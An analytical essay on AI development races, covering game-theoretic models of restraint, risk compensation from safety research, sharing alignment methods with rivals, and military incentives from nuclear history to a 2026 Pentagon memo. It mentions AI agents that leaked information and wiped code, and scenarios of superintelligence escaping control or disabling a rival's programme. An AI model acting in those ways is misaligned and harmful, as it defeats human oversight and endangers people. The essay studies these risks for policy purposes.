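Restraint is harder to maintain when a firm can build a lead in secret. To work out how much secrecy is compatible with restraint, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms see each other's models only at deployment, some time after development.

The delay matters most when danger is moderate. Suppose the firms in the example above discount future profits at 15% a year. With a hazard of 6%, restraint is an equilibrium only if deployment lags development by no more than about two years. With a hazard of 8%, the limit is about eight years. At 10% or more, restraint can be an equilibrium whatever the delay, because each firm has a reason to be careful even if the other isn't. These limits are long because the example assumes slow rates of profit, hazard and discounting. If all three were ten times as fast, the two-year limit would be about eleven weeks.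 Outside evaluators who reported on models before deployment could shorten the delay.

Delays in detecting cheating can also become more dangerous as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI while their computing power continues to grow. At the start of the pause, the less advanced country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, but after two years it would need less than six. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow by then.

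A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop even after seeing the firm stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop. Advancing the more capable technology creates the danger, so the danger ends when both stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point at which advancing would not be worth the risk even if its rival had stopped. A firm can stop there because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

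They then suppose that some rivals never stop, whatever happens. In their main numerical example, the technology is extremely dangerous, with a hazard of 1 per unit of time. If we treat that unit as a year, continuing gives a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If a rival can see a stop immediately, a firm gains by stopping first as long as it thinks the rival is at least 5% likely to be rational. If the news takes two years on average to reach the rival, that threshold rises to about 17%. With that delay, both firms race until disaster if the probability is below about 9%, and they may either stop together or race if it is between 9% and 17%.

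Faster news can backfire in this model because it makes waiting for the other firm to stop less risky. At a confidence of 8%, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes two and a half years on average. If it takes one year, each would rather continue until it sees the other stop, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes the better choice only when the delay falls to about seven months. These confidence levels are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. They aren't estimates of how much trust AI companies need, but the example does show that a small chance of a response can justify restraint when the alternative is almost certain ruin.

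### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

In Gan's model of commercial competition, three companies race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower that probability to about 6%.

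These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies use half of their computing power to make AI more capable, and set the importance of arriving early at the level that would lead them to choose this. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether companies will race this fast, only to work out how much they would have to value arriving early if they did.

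The three companies move faster than would be best for them as a group, for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would destroy all three, but each counts only its own loss and so ignores two-thirds of the harm its speed does to the industry. A company that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger but bears the whole loss from arriving later. Second, the companies are competing for a commercial prize, and arriving early makes a company more likely to win it.

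Gan measures these causes by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, the total danger built up over the race, before a company accepts it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points makes up for receiving profits a month later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the benefit, so it requires 0.75 points even if moving faster doesn't help it win the prize. Competing for the prize adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

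The table shows the probability of catastrophe with and without each cause.

| | Each company counts only its own loss | Each counts the full harm its speed does to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps win the prize | 75% | 33% |
| Speed does not help win the prize | 12% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies first start counting the full harm, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A company that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much relative weight to any benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

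The contest accounts for 65% of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average. The case for blaming commercial rivalry alone is therefore weaker if AI is less dangerous than the main scenario assumes.

Requiring each company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. One reason is that five times as much computing power makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. The companies also respond by racing harder. They increase the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 75%, which is all that the safety requirement leaves, and by the model's formula they finish in about 16 months instead of 18. Adding a common rule on speed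 to the same safety requirement would lower the probability to 4.1%.

In Gan's calculation, companies lose nothing when they take computing power away from customers, so it probably exaggerates how much they would speed up. Even so, it shows a weakness in rules that cover safety work but not speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

### What can one company achieve alone?

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier while the world was "no safer". This would be true in Tan's model but only partly true in Gan's. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

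The company still has a selfish reason not to do it, because its expected payoff drops by about a fifth. Its chance of surviving rises from 25% to 43%, but by the model's formulas its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. A company that also cared about people outside the industry might accept the lower payoff to reduce their risk by 18 percentage points.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a more fragmented industry spends more on speed. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for a firm that achieves it, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, explained in an article by the university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

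Dziuda's explanation is close to Tan's, but in this model firms respond to each other's caution. If a firm commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, but only if they believe the commitment, and all of them may then be better off. Giving every firm more resources makes the race safer below the critical number of firms and more dangerous above it. Limiting computing power could therefore do harm when there are only a few careful firms, but might help in a crowded race.

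### Why the models disagree

Caution can also benefit a developer whose rival never slows down, as long as the cautious developer may still win. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races may still finish first, and it then builds its AI safely. In Gan's model of two countries, the leader is six months ahead, but the other country depends heavily on copying the leader's work. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the other country needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. These times are also scenario assumptions.

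If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% if both paused for that long. Pausing alone for longer would let the other country overtake the leader.

The table compares the models by what they assume about a rival when a developer holds back.

| Model | How the rival responds | Result |
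|---|---|---|
| Tan | It deploys anyway and is equally dangerous | A worse disaster does not slow the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that can change speed | It may slow down after catching up | High danger rules out perpetual racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that can stop once | It stops if it is rational and sees the other stop | Restraint depends on trust and how fast news travels |
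| Gan, three companies | It slows down part of the way | One company's restraint achieves 27% of the benefit of a common rule |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | It slows down if it believes the other's commitment | Too many firms race even when winning has negative value |
| Gan, two countries | It races but needs 12 months to catch up | A 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk from 80% to 29% |

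The hopeful result in the last row depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other. Under this assumption, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7%. If the second country continues until it has finished its own AI, the same pause leaves the probability at 79%. A hostile rival is unlikely to let the winner shut down its programme without a fight. If the winner cannot shut it down, the winner's survival still depends on how careful the rival is.

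## Do better safety methods, or sharing them with an enemy, make a race safer?

A developer that cannot stop its rival could still try to make the rival's AI safer by sharing better methods of alignment or control. Better methods lower the chance of disaster at a given speed of development, but they also give developers an incentive to go faster or to enter a race they would otherwise have avoided. This is called risk compensation, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster.

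Suppose a developer releases four new systems a year, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, for a yearly risk of about 20%. A new method halves the risk of each release, and the developer responds by releasing more often:

6 releases × 2.5% = 15%

10 releases × 2.5% = 25%.

Halving the risk per release lowers the total risk over a year only if the number of releases less than doubles, and raises it if releases more than double.

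The effect on entry is more abrupt. A state that would gain 10 by deploying a system and lose 100 in a disaster will deploy if the risk is below 10%. If research lowers the risk from 12% to 8%, the state deploys a system it would have held back, and the danger rises from zero to 8%. Research that lowers the risk from 8% to 4% halves the danger, because the state would have deployed anyway.

### Cheaper caution and safer recklessness

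The effect of a better safety method depends largely on whether it reduces how much precautions slow a team down or makes skipping them less dangerous. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with a µ of 1 and an enmity of 1, each take half of the available precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Suppose a method of the first kind halves the slowdown, so that a team's score is c − s/2 instead of c − s. Skipping precautions then gains a team half as much speed, so its equilibrium safety doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the risk disappears.

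Now suppose that the speed cost stays the same, but a winner that takes no precautions causes a disaster with probability ρ instead of with certainty. A small cut of ε in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by ε, which is worth ε times the chance that its AI works safely. The cut adds ρε to the danger if the team would have won anyway, which happens half the time. The two balance when

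chance that the AI works safely = ρ/2.

If ρ falls from 1 to 0.8, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 60%, because the teams drop half of their precautions. The risk peaks at 67% when ρ is two-thirds and the teams have no precautions left to drop. Further improvements lower the risk, but it falls below the original 50% only when ρ is less than one half.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms contains a similar contrast. In the earlier example, the safety threshold rises at half of full development speed, and both racing and restraint are equilibria when the yearly hazard above the threshold is between 5% and 10%. If faster safety research makes the threshold rise at three-quarters of full speed, that range falls to between 2.5% and 5%, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 6%. But if a new method lowers the hazard from 6% to 4% and leaves the threshold's speed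 unchanged, lasting restraint is no longer an equilibrium and the firms race.

Faster safety research is not always enough either. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as full-speed development.

### When enemies respond better than friends

Stafford and colleagues examine risk compensation between two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a less capable version that it understands better. The most capable version is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that has mastered the technology can deploy it without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

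In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead and the less capable version carries a 5% risk. The laggard holds back if the risk of the most capable version is above about 17%. If research lowers that risk from 18% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 9% to about 17%, by the model's formulas. This is because at 18% the laggard waits and the leader uses the less capable version, while at 16% both deploy the most capable version they have. Researchers would need to bring the risk of the most capable version below about 9% to make the race safer than it was originally.

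At an enmity of 0.6, the same improvement lowers the chance of disaster from about 19% to 17%, because both states would have deployed their most capable versions even at 18%. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when rivals are very hostile, since they are already taking the risks that it might tempt friendlier rivals to take. Hostility itself, however, never lowers the danger in the model and often raises it.

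The calculation assumes that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium, which real governments may fail to do. It also treats a state's knowledge as a few distinct levels, which probably makes the jumps in risk sharper than they would be in practice. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share results until doing so would substantially reduce the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that safety research is usually harmful.

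### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power, which developers need for both safety research and capability research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between the two. A developer's performance relative to its rivals determines its chance of winning, and a disaster harms everyone.

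The parameters α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when θ is above it.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer has odds of 4 to 1 of avoiding a disaster, a 20% risk. It then quadruples its computing power and splits it between performance and safety in the same proportions as before. The additional safety research would double its odds, but its performance also doubles, which divides the odds by 2 to the power θ. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1 and the risk falls to 15%. If θ is 2, the odds worsen to 2 to 1 and the risk rises to 33%.

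Whether cheap chips make AI safer therefore depends on a number that nobody knows. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. Their model assumes a fixed number of developers, so it leaves out newcomers that cheap computing power might attract. They tested their claims by computer on many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically.

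A government could instead subsidise only one developer. A large enough subsidy makes the risk of disaster as small as the government wants, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing. This assumes that the developer gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win. A small subsidy can increase the danger by intensifying the race.

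It is also not obvious which developer to subsidise. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping its rival, though the safest policy may be to help neither. Helping a developer that believes safety is hard to achieve is reliably beneficial only if its rival thinks safety is far easier and only the winner can cause a disaster. When developers differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose. Subsidising the one with more to lose pushes its rival to cut corners, whereas the one with more to lose will cut fewer corners if it falls behind.

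### Is safety a competitive strength?

In Jensen and colleagues' model, θ can be low or even negative if customers buy only safe products. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they often crashed. A developer in such a market doesn't have to choose between safety and success.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for RAND, extends this argument to nations. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents", a term adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. Jackson argues that countries should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the losses from such incidents. He borrows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's image of a sprint to build advanced AI that leads into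 a marathon to use it.

Suppose one country adopts advanced AI two years before another. Both earn $100 billion a year from it, but incidents cost the first country $40 billion a year and the second only $10 billion. The first keeps $60 billion a year and the second $90 billion, so the second country's total catches up six years after the first one started. If the first country can use its early lead to stop the second from adopting AI, the second never catches up.

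This is a good argument for preventing frequent failures. An agent that deletes files every month annoys its users, and they can see when a better one stops doing so. They see much less evidence of protection against a rare disaster. If a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, a company that skips it still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it does, its record is as clean as a more careful company's, and its costs are lower. Customers cannot reward the more careful company unless they can examine its precautions, and that company's managers may come to doubt that the precautions were worth the money.

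Jackson's argument is mainly about these frequent incidents, which cost millions to billions of dollars, and how countries recover from them. Many of the measures apply to deploying AI rather than training it. A backup power supply or a well-rehearsed emergency plan can limit the damage from an ordinary failure, but would do little against a system that had overpowered the state. Other measures, such as better monitoring, might catch both a clumsy agent and a dangerous one. But a developer may fix the failures that customers notice and take the improvement as evidence that the rare danger has gone too.

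### Would a hostile state want its enemy's AI to be safer?

An enemy's accident can cross borders, so a state may gain from preventing it. Let w be the chance that the enemy finishes first, and suppose that sharing a safety method lowers the enemy's risk of disaster by d. If a disaster would ruin both sides, the state's gain from sharing is

w × d × (1 − e),

where e is its enmity and 1 is the difference in value between its own safe victory and a disaster. If w is 50% and d is 10 percentage points, sharing is worth 0.0475 to a state with an enmity of 0.05 and half of 0.05, or 0.025, to one with an enmity of 0.5. It is worth nothing at an enmity of 1 and less than nothing above that.

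Sharing becomes less attractive if it also speeds up the enemy. Suppose the method lowers the enemy's risk from 30% to 20%, which is also the state's own risk, but raises the enemy's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The state with an enmity of 0.05 still gains 0.0435, but the state with an enmity of 0.5 loses 0.015 and should keep the method secret. So a state can dislike its enemy intensely and still gain from helping it, if disaster would be much worse than defeat.

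None of this applies if the accident would harm only the enemy, because a hostile state might then welcome it. The calculation also assumes that the enemy does not respond to the shared method by dropping other precautions. However, sharing could remove one reason for haste. In Tan's model, a state hurries partly because it thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, and a shared method would narrow that difference.

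### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from launching or detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. According to Stafford and colleagues, President Eisenhower had authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this increased the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Those locks could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a weapon without permission and perhaps destroying American cities, so the United States had a selfish reason to want the Soviet Union to install locks too.

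That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech. The United States let the Soviet Union know that the locks existed, what they were for and roughly how they worked, but kept the codes and detailed designs secret. The Soviet Union later had its own locks. It is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear losing control of their weapons.

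In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding compares this case with later ones to explain why some attempts to share nuclear safety technology succeed and others fail. He emphasises the technology's complexity. A capable country could build a simple lock once it knew the idea. More advanced locks are closely tied to a warhead's design, so helping another country install them requires engineers to work together and risks exposing secrets on both sides. Such transfers depend on trust between the experts as well as willing governments.

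American and Russian weapons laboratories built trust after the Cold War and worked together to protect Russian nuclear material. Exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of espionage. After the September 11 attacks, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal but withheld its most advanced locks. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

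### Could states share AI safety methods in the same way?

The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states publish their alignment methods and keep their capabilities secret. It argues that a state gives up almost nothing by publishing these methods, because they protect against loss of control but don't help anyone win wars or build better products. A rival could also inspect the published code for hidden switches, which would address Pakistan's worry about the locks.

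This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety is a competitive strength. If alignment makes a system more useful, publishing the method gives a rival part of that advantage. If it doesn't, sharing the method gives little away, but companies have less commercial reason to develop it. The essay partly acknowledges this problem, noting for example that training AI on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more capable. It proposes removing the details that would help with capabilities and accepting a small loss where that is impossible.

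The loss may not always be small. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, warns that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can itself advance capabilities. Even a test for dangerous behaviour might reveal what its developer's most advanced system can do. States would probably lose less by sharing general findings, warnings about failures and tests designed for widely available systems. These are closest to the early nuclear locks, since a rival can use them without seeing the system they came from. Methods that work only after months of adjustment to a particular system would be more like the advanced locks, and a rival might not be able to use them from published code alone.

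A method that reveals no secrets could still lead a rival to deploy sooner. The nuclear locks carried less of this risk because both countries had already deployed their weapons. But a partial solution might persuade a state to deploy an AI system that it was holding back because it could not control it. Better safety methods may also not slow developers that are already racing. In Gan's model of competing companies, safety audits can lower the risk but do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up.

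A state could therefore ask for restraint in return for its help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

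## How does military pressure change the incentive to keep AI under control?

States that cannot agree on restraint will look to their armed forces for protection, and those forces increasingly rely on AI. A soldier standing next to a weapon has a direct reason to want it under control. But armies keep their failures secret, fear that an enemy will strike first, and cannot always wait for tests to finish. These pressures can outweigh the soldier's reason for caution.

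### Why commanders want weapons that obey

Militaries have a strong incentive not to field weapons they cannot control, because such weapons are ineffective as well as dangerous. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later oversaw the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this incentive in *When Speed Kills* (2019). A commander who sends drones to destroy a bridge plans the rest of the battle expecting them to attack it. If they attack a different bridge, the enemy can still cross the intended target, and friendly troops may be standing on the bridge the drones attack.

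An army that loses control of its weapons bears much of the harm itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which can track and engage targets automatically, shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's revised 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required realistic testing and designs that leave commanders an appropriate degree of judgement over the use of force.

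This kind of caution protects only an army's own side. At the Battle of Loos in 1915, the British released chlorine gas from cylinders, and in places the wind blew it back over their own trenches. More than 2,000 British soldiers became gas casualties. The army responded by finding better ways to deliver gas, such as shells and projectors that released it over the German lines, which made it safer for the British to use and more effective against the Germans.

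An army is most likely to pay for alignment and control when failures hurt its own side often enough for it to notice. Like a company's customers, it has much less evidence about whether it is protected against a rare disaster.

### Why defeat can look nearer than an accident

Suppose that fielding an AI system now carries some risk of disaster, and that six more months of testing would remove it. If a war broke out during those months, fighting without the system would raise the state's chance of defeat by 10 percentage points. Enmity, in this case, is the loss from defeat as a share of the loss from a disaster. The state gains by fielding the system immediately if the risk of disaster is below

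enmity × chance of war × 10%.

With an enmity of 0.05 and a 1% chance of war, the state should accept up to a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster. Once war has begun, it should accept up to 1 in 200, a hundred times as much, even though its enmity and the harm from a disaster are unchanged. At an enmity of 1, the wartime limit would be 10%.

The calculation also assumes that officials judge both dangers correctly. They can photograph an enemy's tanks and count its missiles, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape, so they may underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

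The scientists who built the atomic bomb faced a choice of this kind in 1942, when they feared that Germany was ahead. At a meeting in Berkeley that July, Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air, which would burn the atmosphere and kill everyone. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research. Compton recalled in his memoirs that he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which puts his enmity well below 1, even towards Hitler.

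The physicist Hans Bethe checked Teller's reasoning and found that the burning nitrogen would radiate energy faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 1946 Los Alamos report, a year after the first test. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. The figure comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of odds. It is therefore doubtful that anyone applied such a threshold. At face value, three in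 a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials racing for superintelligence might accept a 10% risk, which is more than 30,000 times as high.

The episode is evidence that a military project can take time to check for a danger to its own side in the middle of a war. But the check took a few physicists only some weeks and did not delay the bomb. Nobody knows what Compton would have done if Bethe had reported a 1% risk and asked for another two years.

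Weapon designers have also made serious miscalculations. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American scientists assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of about six, and its fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Those scientists had well-tested laws of physics to work from, but nobody has comparable laws for calculating whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

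### Weapons that must always work and never misfire

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver wrote that leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. These demands conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer from launching a missile may also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with headquarters.

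An AI-controlled drone presents the same difficulty. Its designers might program it to land whenever it loses contact with its operator, which gives the operator a reliable way to stop it. An enemy could then ground the whole fleet by jamming the radio link. If the drone instead continues its mission without contact, it can't receive an order to turn back. Many control measures, including human approval for important actions, serve the demand for "never". A commander who is losing a battle may see them mainly as openings for the enemy.

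Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. One happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were already moving when an officer drove out to stop them. The fighters were armed and waiting because of the crisis, so a wiring fault that might otherwise have caused little trouble nearly put nuclear weapons in the air.

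Sagan found that the military was slow to learn from such incidents, partly because officers had reasons to hide them or report them as successes. Accidents did eventually change some practices. In the 1960s the United States kept some of its nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Bombers crashed and dropped hydrogen bombs on North Carolina in 1961 and on Spain in 1966, yet the flights continued. The air force stopped them in 1968, after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning base in Greenland. By then the United States had about a thousand long-range missiles in protected silos and more on submarines, so it could end the flights without giving up much protection against a surprise attack.

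### When waiting invites an attack

The bomber flights were a response to the fear of a first strike, and the same fear can lead a state to use an AI system before it is ready. Suppose that three more months of testing would lower the risk of a disastrous malfunction from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that fielding the system would deter an attack, and that there is a 15% chance of an attack if the state waits. A malfunction would cost the state 100 and an attack would cost it 60. The average costs are

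field it now: 10% × 100 = 10

wait: 15% × 60 + 85% × 2% × 100 = 10.7.

The state therefore fields the system without finishing the tests. If it could protect its forces well enough to cut its losses in an attack from 60 to 20, it would lose only 4.7 by waiting, and finishing the tests would be the better choice.

This is one reason to prefer resilience to speed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against AI-enabled attacks. The strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. In the terms of the racing models, a country that can survive coming second has lower enmity, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety.

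Experts disagree about whether AI would make a successful first strike possible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons. The attacker could never rehearse the operation, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect their controls from outside networks. Karl Mueller of RAND replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it may attack even if it is wrong.

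Such beliefs are hard to correct, because AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can. Rendall and colleagues point out that two states could each expect to win the same war, or could enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised their systems. They also worry that weaker states might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI as they fall behind. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a nuclear response. A weaker state might accept a less reliable system because it fears its human commanders would die before they could respond.

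Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster and more transparent race could make war less likely. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers speed the problem, because companies and countries are already cutting corners on safety to keep up. A shorter race might reduce the chance of a war starting by mistake, but it would also leave less time to learn how to control the AI.

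### What secrecy hides

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. At least 66 people died. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The city had more than a million people, and many more of them could have died if the wind had been different.

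The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so its officials could not admit the leak without revealing that they were breaking the treaty. They blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Boris Yeltsin, who led the region's Communist Party at the time, acknowledged as Russia's president in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

After a leak from its anthrax programme killed Soviet citizens, the Soviet government moved production to Stepnogorsk, a remote town in Kazakhstan, and enlarged it. A simple version of the argument from self-interest might have predicted that the government would close the programme. By Alibek's account, the new plant could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. The move reduced the harm the Soviet Union would suffer from another leak, but did nothing to reduce the harm its weapons could do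 to others.

Secrecy had also weakened the pressure for safety before the accident. The people living downwind had the strongest reason to demand reliable filters, but they did not know what the laboratory was making. A classified AI project would similarly lose the scrutiny of outside researchers, journalists and local residents. Its managers could also hide a fault from their superiors more easily.

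Secrecy and haste can hide faults even in weapons that everyone involved wants to work. The American navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, whose magnetic exploder was so secret and expensive that the navy had hardly tested it with live warheads. The torpedo ran too deep and often exploded too early or not at all. Submarine commanders complained, but the officials responsible for the torpedo blamed the crews. The navy did not fix the main faults until late 1943, nearly two years after entering the war, even though they mostly harmed its own side and it had every selfish reason to find them.

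In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but warns that it does not guarantee security, because weapons that may deter an enemy's attack cannot prevent an accident. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he predicts that new technologies will bring accidents, unexpected interactions and sabotage, and that the American military will sometimes lose control of what it creates.

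Danzig doubts that requiring a person to approve what a machine does, known as keeping a human in the loop, will prevent this. That person often relies on information from the same machines and may have only seconds to decide. These constraints also limit what the American and Chinese presidents can achieve by promising to keep humans in charge of military AI.

The dangers add up across countries. If five militaries each have a 2% chance per year of a serious AI accident, the chance of at least one is about 10% in the first year and about 64% over ten years. Since an escaped virus or computer program can cross borders, Danzig recommends that the United States plan for accidents together with other countries, including its adversaries. None of the accidents he describes came close to ruining the country responsible, so they are better evidence that militaries have accidents than that an accident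 could ruin a country.

### The Pentagon's decision to put speed first

On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo setting out an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and he tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

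In the memo, Hegseth instructs that the department should be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and that this ability should be a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. He lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that can slow deployment. A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

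Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment". Most readers have taken it to refer to AI systems, though it could conceivably refer to offices that fail to coordinate. If it does refer to AI systems, the memo gives no estimate of either risk and names no type of system for which alignment should come first, so an assistant that summarises emails and an agent that helps select targets fall under the same rule. A later US Navy strategy adopts the same tradeoff, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

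There is a reasonable argument for some of this haste. Soldiers who use a system every day will find its common faults sooner than a committee will, and Hegseth wants their feedback within days. Old software can also be dangerous, and in most military uses of AI a mistake would do little harm. The argument is weaker for faults that appear only once in a thousand operations, or only in a real war, because early use may reveal them too late.

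Hegseth also tells the department to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". In the earlier calculation, the outbreak of war raises the acceptable risk of disaster from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. An official who used the wartime figure in peacetime would accept 100 times the risk that the state's own interests justify. A rule like this would apply equally in years without a war, although the United States did go to war with Iran seven weeks after the memo.

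Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* criticises the Pentagon for measuring success by how fast it adopts AI rather than how reliably the technology works. This is slightly unfair, since the Pentagon's memo also calls for measures of "mission impact". But the memo requires monthly reports on speed and no comparable count of accidents or failures. Officers who want promotion therefore have more reason to adopt AI quickly than to make sure it is reliable.

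### The school in Minab

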